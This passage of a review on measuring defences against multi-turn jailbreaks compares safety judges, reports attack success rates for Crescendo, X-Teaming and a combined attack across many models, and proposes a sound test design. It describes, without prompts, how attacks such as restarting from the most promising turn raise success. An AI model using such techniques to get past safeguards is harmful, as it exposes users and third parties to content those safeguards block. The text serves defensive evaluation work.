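Here a is the number of conversations that both sources label as successful attacks, b is the number that only the first labels as successful, c is the number that only the second labels as successful, and d is the number that both label as failures. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no association.

Suppose two judges read the same 1,000 conversations and each finds 100 successful attacks, but only 50 of these are the same. Both report a 10% attack success rate, and they agree on 900 conversations. Yet the correlation between their verdicts (φ) is only 0.44, because each rejects half of the other's successes. Ma and colleagues found moderate agreement between every pair they compared. The defender's own decision agreed with the judges about as well as the judges agreed with each other.

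Judges can also disagree about the overall rate. This table shows safe rates for versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The automated attacks are the closest to the training data.

| Judge | Untrained, human attacks | Rule reward, human attacks | Rule reward, automated attacks | X-Boundary, automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.0% | 58.5% | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48.5% | 69.3% | 99.6% | 97.7% |
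| StrongREJECT | 50.9% | 74.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Llama-Guard-3 | 60.3% | 77.8% | 99.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 47.3% | 69.6% | 98.4% | 36.8% |
| HarmBench-13B | 49.0% | 73.0% | 99.8% | 95.2% |

The untrained model scores higher with Llama-Guard-3 as the judge (60.3%) than the trained model does with GPT-5-mini (58.5%). If these figures came from separate papers, a reader could conclude that training achieved nothing. But within each row, training adds between 17 and 24 points. Differences measured with one judge in one study are much more trustworthy than the rates.

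The last column shows that this rule has exceptions. If a judge misses a share m of successful attacks and wrongly flags a share f of the failed ones, a defender with a true attack success rate of s gets a measured rate of

(1 − m) · s + f · (1 − s)

If a judge has the same error rates on two defenders, the measured difference between them is the true difference times (1 − m − f), where m is the judge's miss rate and f is its false-positive rate. With m at 30% and f at 10%, a real gap of 20 points shrinks to 12, but the better defender still looks better. Error rates evidently differ between defenders, since X-Boundary trails the rule reward on automated attacks by less than a point when GPT-5-mini is the judge and by 62 points when Qwen3Guard is.

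GPT-5-mini's ratings show that DPO, *MTSA* and Yan and colleagues' method each made Llama about seven points safer on the automated attacks, but all five other judges rate the three trained models as less safe than the untrained one. This reversal does not appear on the other four test sets, so the untrained model's scores on the automated attacks may contain an error.

One of the five additional judges, HarmBench-13B, also supplied the judge reward during training, so it is not an independent judge of defenders trained with that reward. Ma and colleagues describe all five judges as held out from training, which is true for defenders trained with the rule reward but not for these. On Qwen3-8B, the rule reward ranked first or second in all 25 combinations of additional judge and test set, while the judge reward fell outside the top two in nine.

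Song and colleagues checked two judges against people and found that neither was reliable for every model. They used *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

On replies from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Llama Guard agreed with people 77.2% of the time, but κ was only 0.145, which implies that about 73% agreement would have occurred by chance. The GPT judge agreed with people on only 13.4% of the same replies, with κ near zero. On replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the GPT judge agreed with people more closely than Llama Guard did, with κ of 0.738 compared with 0.526. Two newer judges still differed by about 30 percentage points on the attack success rate for the DeepSeek model.

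The judge that comes with an attack may also overstate the attack's success rate. Zhang and colleagues found that the foot-in-the-door attack's success rate against GPT-5 was 71.1% according to its own judge, but 12.0% when all three judges had to agree. The 12.0% figure may be too low, because one mistaken judge is enough to rule out a real success, but the 71.1% figure is still hard to trust.

### Were the older methods given a fair chance?

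A new method looks better if its rivals run with poor settings. On Qwen3-8B, four older methods had no effect at first, although the same settings had worked on Llama. Ma and colleagues had to change each one:

- DPO needed a higher learning rate and eight passes through the data.
- Yan and colleagues' method produces two sets of preference pairs. In one, only 32% of the preferred replies were refusals, so Ma and colleagues used the other, where 89% were.
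- *MTSA* needed its rewards at their original scale.
- X-Boundary needed its multi-turn borderline examples and a rescaled loss. The internal activations that it trains are about 18 times larger in Qwen than in Llama, so the part of the loss that preserves existing behaviour had overwhelmed the part that erases harmful answers.

With those changes, DPO, *MTSA* and Yan and colleagues' method became the strongest of the older methods on Qwen. A less careful study would have skipped the changes and reported that none of the three methods works on Qwen.

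The repairs also cast doubt on the unrepaired results. SDGO, the older method based on reinforcement learning, barely helped either model. Poor settings could explain this, so the result is weak evidence that reinforcement learning contributes little without a stated decision. The same doubt applies to the contrastive-erasure study, in which every older method barely helped or made the model worse.

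Ma and colleagues' confidence intervals account for chance variation in the test conversations, but not for variation between training runs or the effect of better settings, so these doubts remain.

### Beyond 8 billion parameters

Most of these defences come from experiments on models with about 8 billion parameters, and size alone is a poor guide to how larger models would behave. Zhang and colleagues built an attack that combines Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's revisions and retries. Its success rate rose from 71.1% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 88.7% on the 70-billion-parameter version, but fell from 88.7% on the smaller of two NVIDIA Nemotron 3 models to 56.0% on the larger.

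They ran the same three attacks on 21 models, using 159 harmful requests, one judge with a five-point scale and a fixed budget. Some of the attack success rates were:

| Model | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 3.1% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 32.7% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% | 40.3% | 63.5% |
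| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.8% | 73.0% | 82.4% |

Crescendo succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost a third of the time, but testing only with X-Teaming would have made the model look nearly immune. Attack success rates for commercial models may reflect the filters and monitors around a model as well as its training.

Wei and colleagues tested newer models with X-Teaming and the same number of requests. When an attack failed after five turns, the attacker got five more. In one version, the attacker continued the failed conversation, and in another, it returned to the most promising turn and kept only the messages needed to reach that point.

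| Model | After five turns | Five more turns, same conversation | Five more turns from the best point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% | 63.5% |

GPT-5.6 Luna's rate more than doubles from the first column to the last, which a test that stopped at five turns would have missed. The attacker in the last column has an extra advantage, because it gets additional trial runs against the target to find the necessary messages.

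Cisco, which sells security products, reports that attack success rose from 2.19% with single messages to 11.16% over several turns on Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.74% to 24.68% on GPT-5.4. On Grok 4.1 Fast, the multi-turn rate was about 45 percentage points lower with reasoning turned on, so a model's name alone is not enough to identify what somebody tested.

Developers mostly compare each new model with their own previous one. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 behaves similarly to Opus 4.8 over multiple turns, and found that it handled harmful requests better with claude.ai's safety instructions than through the bare API. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult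 requests from real use and human testers, including cases where the danger emerges from context.

These comparisons help track one company's progress, but they do not show how much of that progress came from training against gradual persuasion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and the same caution applies here.

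### What a convincing test would include

Ulurmak and Kurban recommend fixing the number of attempts in advance and recording each attack result with its target, judge and access conditions. Tests of gradual persuasion should also use attackers that the defender did not face in training and that can adapt to it. For example, a developer could freeze the maths tutor after training, then give human testers and a learning attacker a fixed number of attempts. The developer would also tune the older methods as much as the new one and train each method several times.

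Some conversations should run for 50 turns and some for 200. The decisive turn should come at different points, so that a tutor cannot pass by becoming strict late in the conversation. Some conversations should start after the tutor has already conceded too much.

Each attack would be paired with a similar but benign conversation. Scores on the benign conversations would show whether a tutor resists attacks by refusing harmless requests too, and the developer could compare methods at equal rates of over-refusal. The number of conversations also matters, because even with 500 attacks and a safe rate of 90%, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points either way.

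Several judges, none of them used in training, would score every conversation. People would read the conversations on which the judges disagree, plus a random sample, which is necessary because the judges can all make the same mistake. If the ranking of two methods depended on the judge, the developer would report both rankings.
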